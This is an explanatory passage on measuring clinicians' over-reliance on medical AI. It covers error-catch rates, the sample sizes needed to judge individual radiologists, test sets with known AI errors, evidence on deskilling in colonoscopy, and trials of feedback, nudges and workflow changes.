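Researchers also call correct-to-incorrect switches "negative consultations". *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured them in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. AI improved their overall performance, but about 7% of their assessments were negative consultations. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made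 the resulting errors larger.

Simpler measures of reliance, such as the agreement rate, can mislead. The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the clinician and the AI give the same answer, and it is high whenever both are usually right. Campagner and colleagues analysed four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement was as high as 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. In the study of MRI scans, clinicians stuck so firmly to their first answers that they lost much of the possible benefit.

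For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. This measures the AI's influence on the pathologist, but 0.5 could be too much if the AI was wrong and too little if it was right.

Hospitals should also measure readers' performance separately on the cancers the AI misses and on its false alarms. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers did worse with AI than without it on the cancers it had missed, but better on its false alarms. The test set contained equal numbers of each, so the share of all AI errors that readers caught would have fallen only from about 46% to 39%, even though their detection of the missed cancers fell by 32 points.

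The trial by Guo and colleagues reported several of these measures. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, an error-catch rate of 21.7%. That is almost as low as the rate for the inexperienced mammography readers, and on its own it would suggest severe over-reliance.

The readings without AI suggest instead that most of the uncaught errors occurred in cases the pathologists found difficult anyway. In 93 of the 120 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without AI. Only the remaining 12 were switches from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. More careful checking might not have helped in the 81 readings, although seeing the AI's answer could have discouraged some pathologists from thinking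 again.

Those 12 switches amount to 0.2% of all the readings with AI but 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, so anyone who reports a switch rate should state which cases it covers. The number of different cases also matters. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings with wrong advice came from only 15 patients' cases.

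## Can one clinician's vigilance be measured reliably?

A hospital that scores clinicians separately on the cases the AI got wrong will soon run short of cases. In breast screening, few women have cancer and the software finds most of the cancers, so a radiologist may read for months without encountering one it missed. The share of AI errors a radiologist catches in a single year can therefore depend more on luck than on vigilance.

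### How long it takes to measure one reader

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI misses 10% of the cancers. The radiologist would then see 35 cancers a year, and the AI would miss 3.5 of them.

Suppose the department expects readers to catch half of the cancers the AI misses. In a year with three such cancers, a reader who meets this benchmark in the long run has a one-in-eight chance of catching none. A much weaker reader, who catches 20% in the long run, has about a one-in-ten chance of catching at least two. A manager with one year's results could mistake one reader for the other.

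A standard formula gives the number of AI-missed cancers, *n*, that the department needs to tell the weaker reader's rate from the benchmark:

*n* = [*z*₁ · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the benchmark (0.50) and *p*₁ is the reader's true rate (0.20). Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall if it exists (80% power). The formula gives just over 19, so the test needs 20 cancers. At 3.5 a year, that takes nearly six years.

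With 20 cancers, the department would conclude that a reader fell short of the benchmark if they caught five or fewer. A reader who truly meets the benchmark would catch that few about 2% of the time, so in a national programme with 400 such readers, about eight would fail.

It takes longer to tell two readers apart, because the benchmark is a fixed number but a colleague's true rate is also uncertain. The formula becomes:

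*n* per reader = [*z*₁ · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two readers' rates and *p̄* is their average. For rates of 20% and 50%, each reader has to meet 39 AI-missed cancers, which takes eleven years.

These are also very large differences in vigilance. To distinguish a reader who catches 40% of the cancers the AI misses from a benchmark of 50%, the department would need 194 such cancers, which would take 55 years to accumulate.

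Published figures can replace most of the illustrative ones. *Breast screening*, the English screening programme's guidance for mammogram readers, requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 from screening. In *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance*, Chen and James (2020) give an average of 7.9 detected cancers per 1,000 women for most readers in the programme. The true rate is somewhat higher because this figure excludes cancers that readers missed. Australia's minimum is only 2,000 screening mammograms a year, according to Trieu, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2023) in *Look how far we have come*. The Australian data that Frazer and colleagues used for their simulations contained 8.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and their AI system missed 25% of them.

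| Reader | AI-missed cancers a year | Years to tell 20% from a 50% benchmark | Years to tell two readers apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative: 5,000 mammograms, 7 cancers per 1,000, AI misses 10% | 3.5 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| English minimum: 4,000 mammograms, 7.9 cancers per 1,000, AI misses 10% (illustrative) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Australian minimum: 2,000 mammograms, 8.9 cancers per 1,000, AI misses 25% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

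The time needed to measure a reader's vigilance depends heavily on the AI's miss rate. If Frazer and colleagues' system advised a reader of 5,000 mammograms a year, the department could test that reader against the benchmark in less than two years. But their data included cancers that two human readers had also missed. Many of these may have been practically invisible, which would make a 50% benchmark too demanding.

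Even in four or five years, the hospital would probably update the AI at least once, and the reader's habits could change too. The final figure would then average results across different systems and habits, and it would arrive too late to help the reader improve.

The AI's false prompts are much easier to count than the cancers it misses. If the software wrongly marked 5% of healthy women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 250 false prompts. But a good record on false prompts does not show that a radiologist would catch a cancer the AI missed. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, AI had opposite effects on how readers handled false prompts and how well they caught cancers the AI missed.

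### Late results and uneven cases

The calculations so far assume that the department learns promptly about every cancer the AI missed. In practice, it first learns about the ones somebody caught. If the AI misses four cancers and the only reader catches two, the reader at first appears to have caught two out of two. The other two cancers are found when the women develop symptoms or attend their next screening, which in England is normally three years later.

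Double reading finds some of these cancers sooner. However, the second reader sometimes knows the first reader's decision, which makes it harder to tell whose vigilance the department is measuring. The English software can hide that decision, but services don't have to use this option, and accompanying paperwork may reveal the decision anyway.

When a cancer appears later, someone has to decide whether the reader could have seen it. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes a Norwegian panel's review of the previous mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancers had been found at screening. The panel judged that 22% of the cancers had been obvious on the earlier mammogram, 32% had shown minor signs, and 46% had not been visible. A department would count 266 misses if it included only the obvious cancers, and 658 if it also included those with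 minor signs. The panel also knew that every woman had cancer, which makes a faint shadow look more suspicious than it did at the time.

The department could avoid the wait by having someone re-read a random sample of the mammograms that both the AI and the reader called normal. Hospitals rarely check these cases, and a random sample would contain very few missed cancers. In the illustrative example, a reader who catches half of the AI's misses leaves fewer than two cancers a year among almost 5,000 mammograms. A colleague who re-read one in ten would come across a missed cancer about once every six years.

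Readers also see different patients, which can affect how often they find something. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial. In its first two phases, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having follow-up examinations after an earlier polyp or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. An endoscopist with many follow-up patients would therefore have a high detection rate without being any more careful.

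Statisticians can adjust for differences between patients when they have thousands of cases, but not when they have three or four AI-missed cancers a year. If one radiologist misses two of these cancers in dense breast tissue and a colleague catches two in fatty tissue, where cancers are easier to see, their scores are 0% and 100%, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the patients.

### Standard test sets

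Screening programmes had a version of this problem long before AI, because cancers are rare even when the count includes those that software would catch. Trieu and colleagues explain that measuring sensitivity and specificity from routine work takes years. Britain and Australia therefore also test readers on sets of old mammograms for which the correct answer is already known.

Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that every screening reader in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme. Twice a year, the organisers release a set of 60 cases that deliberately includes more difficult cancers than a reader would meet in routine work, along with normal and benign cases. Readers enter their opinions online and receive individual results, which they can compare with those of all other readers. The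 organisers discourage trainees on short placements from taking part because they would score poorly on such difficult cases.

The Australian scheme, BREAST (BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy), also lets readers test themselves and gives them immediate feedback. Readers usually sign up online or at a workshop or conference, but a lead radiologist may refer them. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* used results from 537 people who took the tests between 2014 and 2021, including 137 trainees.

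Test sets solve several problems because the organisers know from the start which cases are cancers, give every reader the same cases, and can include as many cancers as they like. They also identify extreme results well. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, tested readers in an international screening trial and found that 2.7% had extremely low cancer detection.

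But a test without AI output measures skill without measuring reliance on the AI. In the eye-tracking study, such a test would have recorded how well the readers did alone and missed the drop in their performance when they could see the AI's marks. It could also rank readers in the wrong order if a highly skilled radiologist deferred to the software and a less skilled colleague didn't.

#### Adding known AI errors

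To measure reliance, the organisers could show the AI's output beside each case and include cancers the AI had actually missed. With five such cancers in each twice-yearly set, every reader would see 20 in two years instead of six.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a study funded by the AI company Lunit, tested an AI system on ten PERFORMS sets, 600 cases in all, that British readers had already read. The investigators therefore know which cases the AI got wrong and how people did on the same cases without it. If 70% of readers had found a cancer unaided, and only 40% found it when the AI left it unmarked, the difference would be a good estimate of the harm from the missing mark.

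To assess an individual reader, the organisers could add up the unaided detection rates of all the AI-missed cancers in the test. The total is the number an average reader would be expected to find without AI. A reader who found far fewer would probably be relying too much on the AI or have below-average skill. To tell which, the organisers could show each reader half of these cancers with AI output and half without it, and swap the halves for other readers.

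The test would need enough AI errors to be informative, but not so many that readers stopped trusting the software. In the eye-tracking study, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and any reader who noticed this would have had good reason to ignore the AI. An old version of the software may also make different errors from the current one, so the organisers would have to update the cases after major software updates.

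#### From the test to routine work

A test is only useful if it predicts how readers perform in routine work, and there is some evidence that conventional tests do. Chen and James found that readers' cancer detection and recall rates on the PERFORMS test were positively correlated with their rates in routine screening. Readers with unusually poor PERFORMS results detected an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in routine screening, compared with 7.9 for the others.

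For someone who reads 4,000 mammograms a year, this difference is about three cancers, but chance alone can easily change the annual total by five or six. The investigators detected the difference by comparing groups of readers. A manager could not have done so from one reader's annual figures, which is a good argument for using tests as well.

However, the relationship is too weak to predict much about one person's performance from a test score. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, divided 447 readers into four groups by whether their cancer detection and recall rates were high or low over three years of routine work. Average test scores differed significantly between the groups, but the published statistic (*F* = 5.61, with 3 and 443 degrees of freedom) implies that group membership explained only about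 4% of the variation in scores. This is partly because the routine figures are themselves noisy.

Reliance on AI is probably harder to test than skill. A radiologist who cannot recognise a subtle cancer will miss it both in a test and at work, but one who usually only glances at unmarked mammograms can read 60 test cases carefully when they know they are being scored. Test sets also contain far more cancers than routine lists, so readers expect to find them. A poor result on a test that includes AI errors would therefore be more informative than a good one, because the reader would have missed the errors despite having good reason to look for them.

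A hospital could reduce this problem by mixing old cases into the ordinary worklist, together with the AI's original output, so that readers didn't know which ones were tests. It would have to keep the results out of real patients' records, and readers would spend time on mammograms that no patient was waiting for. The hospital would also need to tell readers in advance that it did this, but not when.

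### Measuring the team instead

A department gets results sooner if it pools its readers' data. Ten readers who each read 5,000 mammograms a year would together make 35 readings a year of cancers that the AI had missed. With double reading, these would come from only 17 or 18 women, and when one reader overlooks a cancer, the other is more likely to overlook it too. The department would therefore need between seven months and a little over a year to collect as much information as one reader provides in six years.

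A team average would show whether the department's readers as a group rely too much on the AI, perhaps because the software's settings are poor or the lists are too long, but it would not show which readers need help. An average of 50% could mean that everyone catches half of the AI's misses, or that half the team catches 80% and the other half 20%. According to the English guidance, figures for a whole service can hide differences between individuals, and readers are expected to compare their own results with their peers'.

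Statisticians can move each reader's score towards the team average, and move it further when the reader has fewer cases. For example, if the team average is 50%, they might add ten hypothetical cases to each reader's record and count five as caught. A reader who caught none of four AI-missed cancers would then have an estimated rate of 5 out of 14, or 36%, instead of zero. This is fairer to a reader who has been unlucky, but it can make a careless one look nearly average for years.

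### Using AI to audit clinicians

A second AI system could re-read every mammogram that the reader and the first AI had called normal, and pass any suspicious ones to a panel of radiologists. Random checks find almost no missed cancers because people can re-read only a small fraction of cases. Software can re-read all of them within days, well before patients have symptoms, so an audit might also benefit the women whose cancers it found.

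The weakness is that the auditor may miss the same cancers as the adviser. Suppose a team's adviser misses 40 cancers and the readers catch 20 of them, a true error-catch rate of 50%. The table shows what the hospital would conclude with different auditors.

| Auditor | Finds, of the 20 cancers that adviser and readers missed | Apparent error-catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses 10%, unrelated to the adviser's errors | 18 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
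| Misses 80% of what the adviser misses | 4 | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Is the same system as the adviser | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Two systems can easily miss the same cancers, even if different companies make them, because some cancers barely show on a mammogram and developers may have trained both systems on similar images. A hospital can test for this before it relies on an auditor by running the auditor on past cancers that the adviser is known to have missed. Testing the auditor on cancers in general would not be enough, because the ones the adviser missed are likely to be harder to detect.

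Letting the auditor mark readers right or wrong would be worse. A radiologist who correctly overruled the adviser would lose points whenever the auditor agreed with the adviser, and could improve their score by deferring. An auditor should only choose cases for people to examine, and the score should depend on a biopsy or later follow-up.

Test sets can also help to check the AI used as an auditor. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* quotes researchers who tested an AI system on PERFORMS cases and suggested that schemes like PERFORMS could regularly assess AI in much the same way as human readers.

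### Switching the AI off

Hospitals could also have clinicians work without AI for certain periods to test whether they still have the skill to find what the software misses. A clinician with automation bias may be able to find a cancer alone but defer to the AI when it is available, whereas a clinician with deskilling, the researchers' term for loss of skill, would miss the cancer either way.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done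 without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

The adenoma detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

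The comparison was not randomised, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but also included more men, which would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, or how long the endoscopists spent on the examination. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation could have affected the results.

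The AI-assisted colonoscopies are another reason for caution. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their unaided rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so we would expect a rate above 28.4% if the patients had stayed the same. The endoscopists could have become less careful even with the AI on, but it seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In that case, deskilling would account for only part of the drop in unaided detection, or none of it.

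Detection rates also fell much more at the two centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a later reply to letters about the study, they said it was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

#### Attempts to repeat the finding

Two other studies have not found the same loss. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the investigators withdrew it. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its withdrawal. The rate for the seven less experienced ones was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Neither group's rate after withdrawal differed significantly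 from its rate before AI.

The confidence interval for the experienced group (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. However, the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm. The Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any decline may have been mainly in small adenomas, which the Norwegian trial could not detect.

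*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, compared 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre where half of the rooms had AI. Unaided detection did not decline over three years, and it improved among endoscopists who started with high detection rates. The arrangement is closer to the Polish one because the centre performed colonoscopies with and without AI throughout. However, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

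Overall, the evidence for lasting deskilling in experienced endoscopists is weak. They may still lose some skill temporarily while they alternate between working with and without AI, and a randomised trial could test this.

#### What unaided periods can measure

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. They also recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Their reasoning is that clinicians will naturally practise a task less when software does it reliably, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed to catch its failures disappear.

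A radiology department could learn more from these periods by running the AI in the background with its output hidden. It would then know which cancers the AI had missed, and could compare how often readers caught such cancers with and without the AI in view. To detect a fall as large as the one in the eye-tracking study, from 71% to 39%, the department would need about 37 readings of AI-missed cancers under each condition. One reader would need 21 years to collect these, while a team of ten could do it in a little over two years.

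Unaided periods are not much better for judging individual endoscopists, even though adenomas are far more common than AI-missed cancers. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate, a hospital would need more than 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and more than 800 from after, but the Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after.

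One experienced endoscopist in the Norwegian trial went from 36.1% in the first phase to 28.5% in the last, with more than 200 colonoscopies in each phase. That drop is larger than the Polish average, but it could still be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues counted six of the 13 endoscopists as deskilled and five as upskilled, which is roughly what one would expect if nobody's ability had changed.

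Measuring unaided skill also means worse care for some patients if the AI works. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that randomised the order in which hospitals for American veterans received AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received it and fell slightly at the others. If AI were equally helpful elsewhere, assessing one endoscopist over 800 unaided colonoscopies would leave about 35 patients with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Simulations would avoid this, but the endoscopists would know they were being tested.

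## Does feedback about AI use work better than feedback on overall results?

Feedback on how clinicians use AI should in principle work better than feedback on overall results, which can hide the errors that most need attention. But no clinical trial appears to have compared the two, or to have given clinicians regular reports on how they handled right and wrong AI advice. The closest randomised evidence in medicine is a trial that benchmarked the AI rather than the physicians, and showed them how reliable its advice was while they were still deciding.

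### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI system's verdict that a mass is benign, and it turns out to be cancer. The radiologist could receive three kinds of feedback:

- An overall score, such as a quarterly report that 94% of their readings were correct. One mistake barely changes the figure, and the radiologist cannot tell that it had anything to do with the AI.
- A reliance report, which separates the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. It might tell the radiologist that they followed six of the AI's eight wrong verdicts and rejected five of its 400 right ones. This could teach them that they check too little, and in which kinds of cases.
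- Information at the moment of decision, such as a warning beside the verdict that the AI is unsure. This comes early enough to change what happens to the patient.

Overall scores and reliance reports both depend on the true diagnosis, which in breast screening can take years to emerge. Software can warn clinicians immediately that the AI may be wrong, but it does so without the true diagnosis, so it can flag only errors for which there is some other evidence. These warnings also describe the AI's advice rather than the clinician's performance.

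### What people learn from their results

Few doctors in the Cochrane trials of audit and feedback had an AI adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an adviser when they find out the right answer straight away. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In most of the experiments, the assistant was a language model that the investigators had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

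When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they adopted a helpful assistant's answer 67% of the time and an unhelpful one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People adjusted to the assistant's record within a few questions, but only if they learned the correct answers.

The first experiment, with 123 psychology students, shows a limit to this learning. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student and was right only about half the time, whatever its earlier record. Students whose assistant had been right four times in a row adopted its answer in 95% of cases overall and in 96% of cases where it was false. Even when the assistant had been wrong four times, 61% of students adopted its answer, though the investigators had picked a question on which the student was unsure. Across all groups, the students' accuracy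 on that question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it.

The students had learned how much to trust the assistant in general, but not when to trust it. This matters for clinical AI, which is usually right. A radiologist who received accurate, immediate feedback on every case would mostly see that the AI was right, and might become more likely to accept its next mistake.

A running score is closer to benchmarking. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. In the 203 cases where a participant started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the participant gave up the right answer 94 times.

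Eighteen participants saw a graph of their own and the AI's performance over time. Any gain in their accuracy could be due to chance (P = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists the graph among the features that significantly improved performance. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 who saw confidence levels for the AI and themselves (P = 0.004), but the groups are too small for the two P values to show that confidence levels work better than the graph.

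### Reports on a clinician's own reliance

Researchers already collect the data that a reliance report would need. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists each classified 24 cases, first unaided and then with AI. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. The researchers could have used the same records to tell each dermatologist how often they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, though 24 cases would give a very rough figure for one person.

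Outside medicine, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested a related kind of feedback. People who used AI to predict incomes learned how well their confidence matched their own accuracy. This could help someone who defers to the AI because they underrate themselves, but they would not learn from it whether they had been following the AI in the wrong cases.

Practice cases may be the quickest way to give clinicians feedback on how they rely on AI. If test sets such as Australia's BREAST included known AI errors, radiologists could learn after each case whether the AI was right and whether they were right to follow it. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that such a set would have to show what the errors look like, since learning only that the AI is usually reliable could make matters worse.

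### Benchmarking the AI: the trial of nudges

The group that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians in Pakistan has since tested a way to help physicians notice such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a "nudge". All evaluated the same six written cases and could consult or ignore the recommendations. The investigators had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

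The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models. The trial's registry entry, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, names the three as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and explains the colours:

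- red if the models' average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy;
- orange if it was above the benchmark but below 100%;
- green if it was 100%, although standard safety warnings remained on the screen.

For example, if ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 85% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 85% and 60%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red. A red light therefore means only that the recommendation deserves less confidence than usual, not that it is probably wrong.

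As in the earlier trial, reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the nudge. Physicians who had seen it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This is good evidence that information at the moment of decision can improve physicians' reasoning when some of the AI's advice is wrong. It is not evidence for Baltzer's proposal, because the nudge benchmarks the AI and not the clinician. Nobody gave the physicians a personal score or told them they would have to justify their answers.

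It is less clear how much the nudge helped physicians catch errors, because the trial's abstract gives only one average for all six cases, three of which had flawed recommendations. If the nudge made a difference only in those three, the gain there would be about 15 points. But some of the overall gain could have come from physicians who saw a green light and accepted good advice they would otherwise have doubted. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little or nothing.

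A red light would also be less reliable in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, about 7 in 8 red lights would mark an error. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, only about 7 in 16 would. Physicians who often found nothing wrong after a red light might start to ignore it.

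Planted errors may also be easier for other models to recognise than ChatGPT's own errors. A case that misleads ChatGPT could also mislead the three models that rate its answer, especially as one of them was GPT-5.1 itself. They could then give a green light to an answer with a serious mistake.

#### When extra information misleads

Other experiments show why the missing breakdown matters. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared plain AI advice with advice broken down by type of input, advice with explanations, and advice with both. Participants relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of decisions with plain advice and 66.9% with both additions. But they had only followed the AI more often, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the AI was right in 75% of trials, a participant who always followed it would have scored 75%.

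*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students chose drugs for patients in 15 written scenarios, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Explanations of the advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

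Showing the AI's uncertainty did not protect the students from wrong advice. Some saw only the recommended drug, while others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation gave students false confidence despite the stated uncertainty. The traffic light in the nudge trial may partly avoid this problem because it draws on other models as well as the one that gave the advice.

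### Changing the workflow instead

A hospital can also change whether or when clinicians see AI output. These changes don't require scoring individual clinicians.

#### Who judges first

Clinicians who decide before they see the AI's answer cannot anchor on it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group gave their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first. In both groups, the AI could then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

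Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a 3.0-point difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Those who went first had averaged 75% on their initial answers, using conventional resources alone. Because that baseline came from the same physicians rather than a separate group, part of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

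Physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Among those who judged first, these scores rose after they saw the AI's analysis in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 8.9-point difference doesn't settle whether judging first is worse, because the investigators planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians could raise their scores by following its advice more closely. The trial therefore shows that both orders can improve diagnosis, but not which one makes physicians better at catching the AI's mistakes.

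Having physicians judge first also had the unexpected effect of influencing the AI, because they had to paste their answers into the system before it gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake cannot correct it, and would also disagree with the physician less often, leaving fewer occasions for the kind of prompt that helped in Liu and Wu's experiment. The software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the physician's.

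#### Withholding doubtful output

Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead. Baltzer suggests a version of this, in which AI stays in the background and offers a result only where it is likely to help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the approach on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure.

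Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients on paper without AI, then six more with it. The AI scored how likely each condition was. About half the clinicians saw every score. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the misleading scores. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was misleading or the system treated it as misleading.

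| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a score for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it. If so, withholding the scores replaced commission errors with errors much like omission errors. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment.

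Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were less affected when the AI deferred. Their rate of missed treatment was two percentage points above their rate without AI, compared with 13 points among those new to such software. Training or feedback might teach people that a deferral doesn't mean the patient needs no treatment. But this was an exploratory comparison, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

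The experiment also tested the idea under favorable conditions, because the investigators used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score, along with a few right ones. A real system would have to rely on something like its own uncertainty, so it would still show wrong scores that had low uncertainty.

#### When the marks appear

*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes an experiment on when to show radiologists an AI's findings. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, three times: without AI, with all the AI's findings visible from the start, and with its marks hidden until they clicked a button. The investigators deliberately included 48 mammograms on which the AI did poorly, either giving a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one.

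| Average AUC | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 102 mammograms the AI scored well | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| The 48 it scored poorly | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

AI improved the radiologists' performance where it was right and worsened it where it was wrong. The timing of the marks made no significant difference. An AUC below 0.5 means they tended to rate the healthy women in that set as more suspicious than the women with cancer. They did so even without AI, so the images were difficult for people too.

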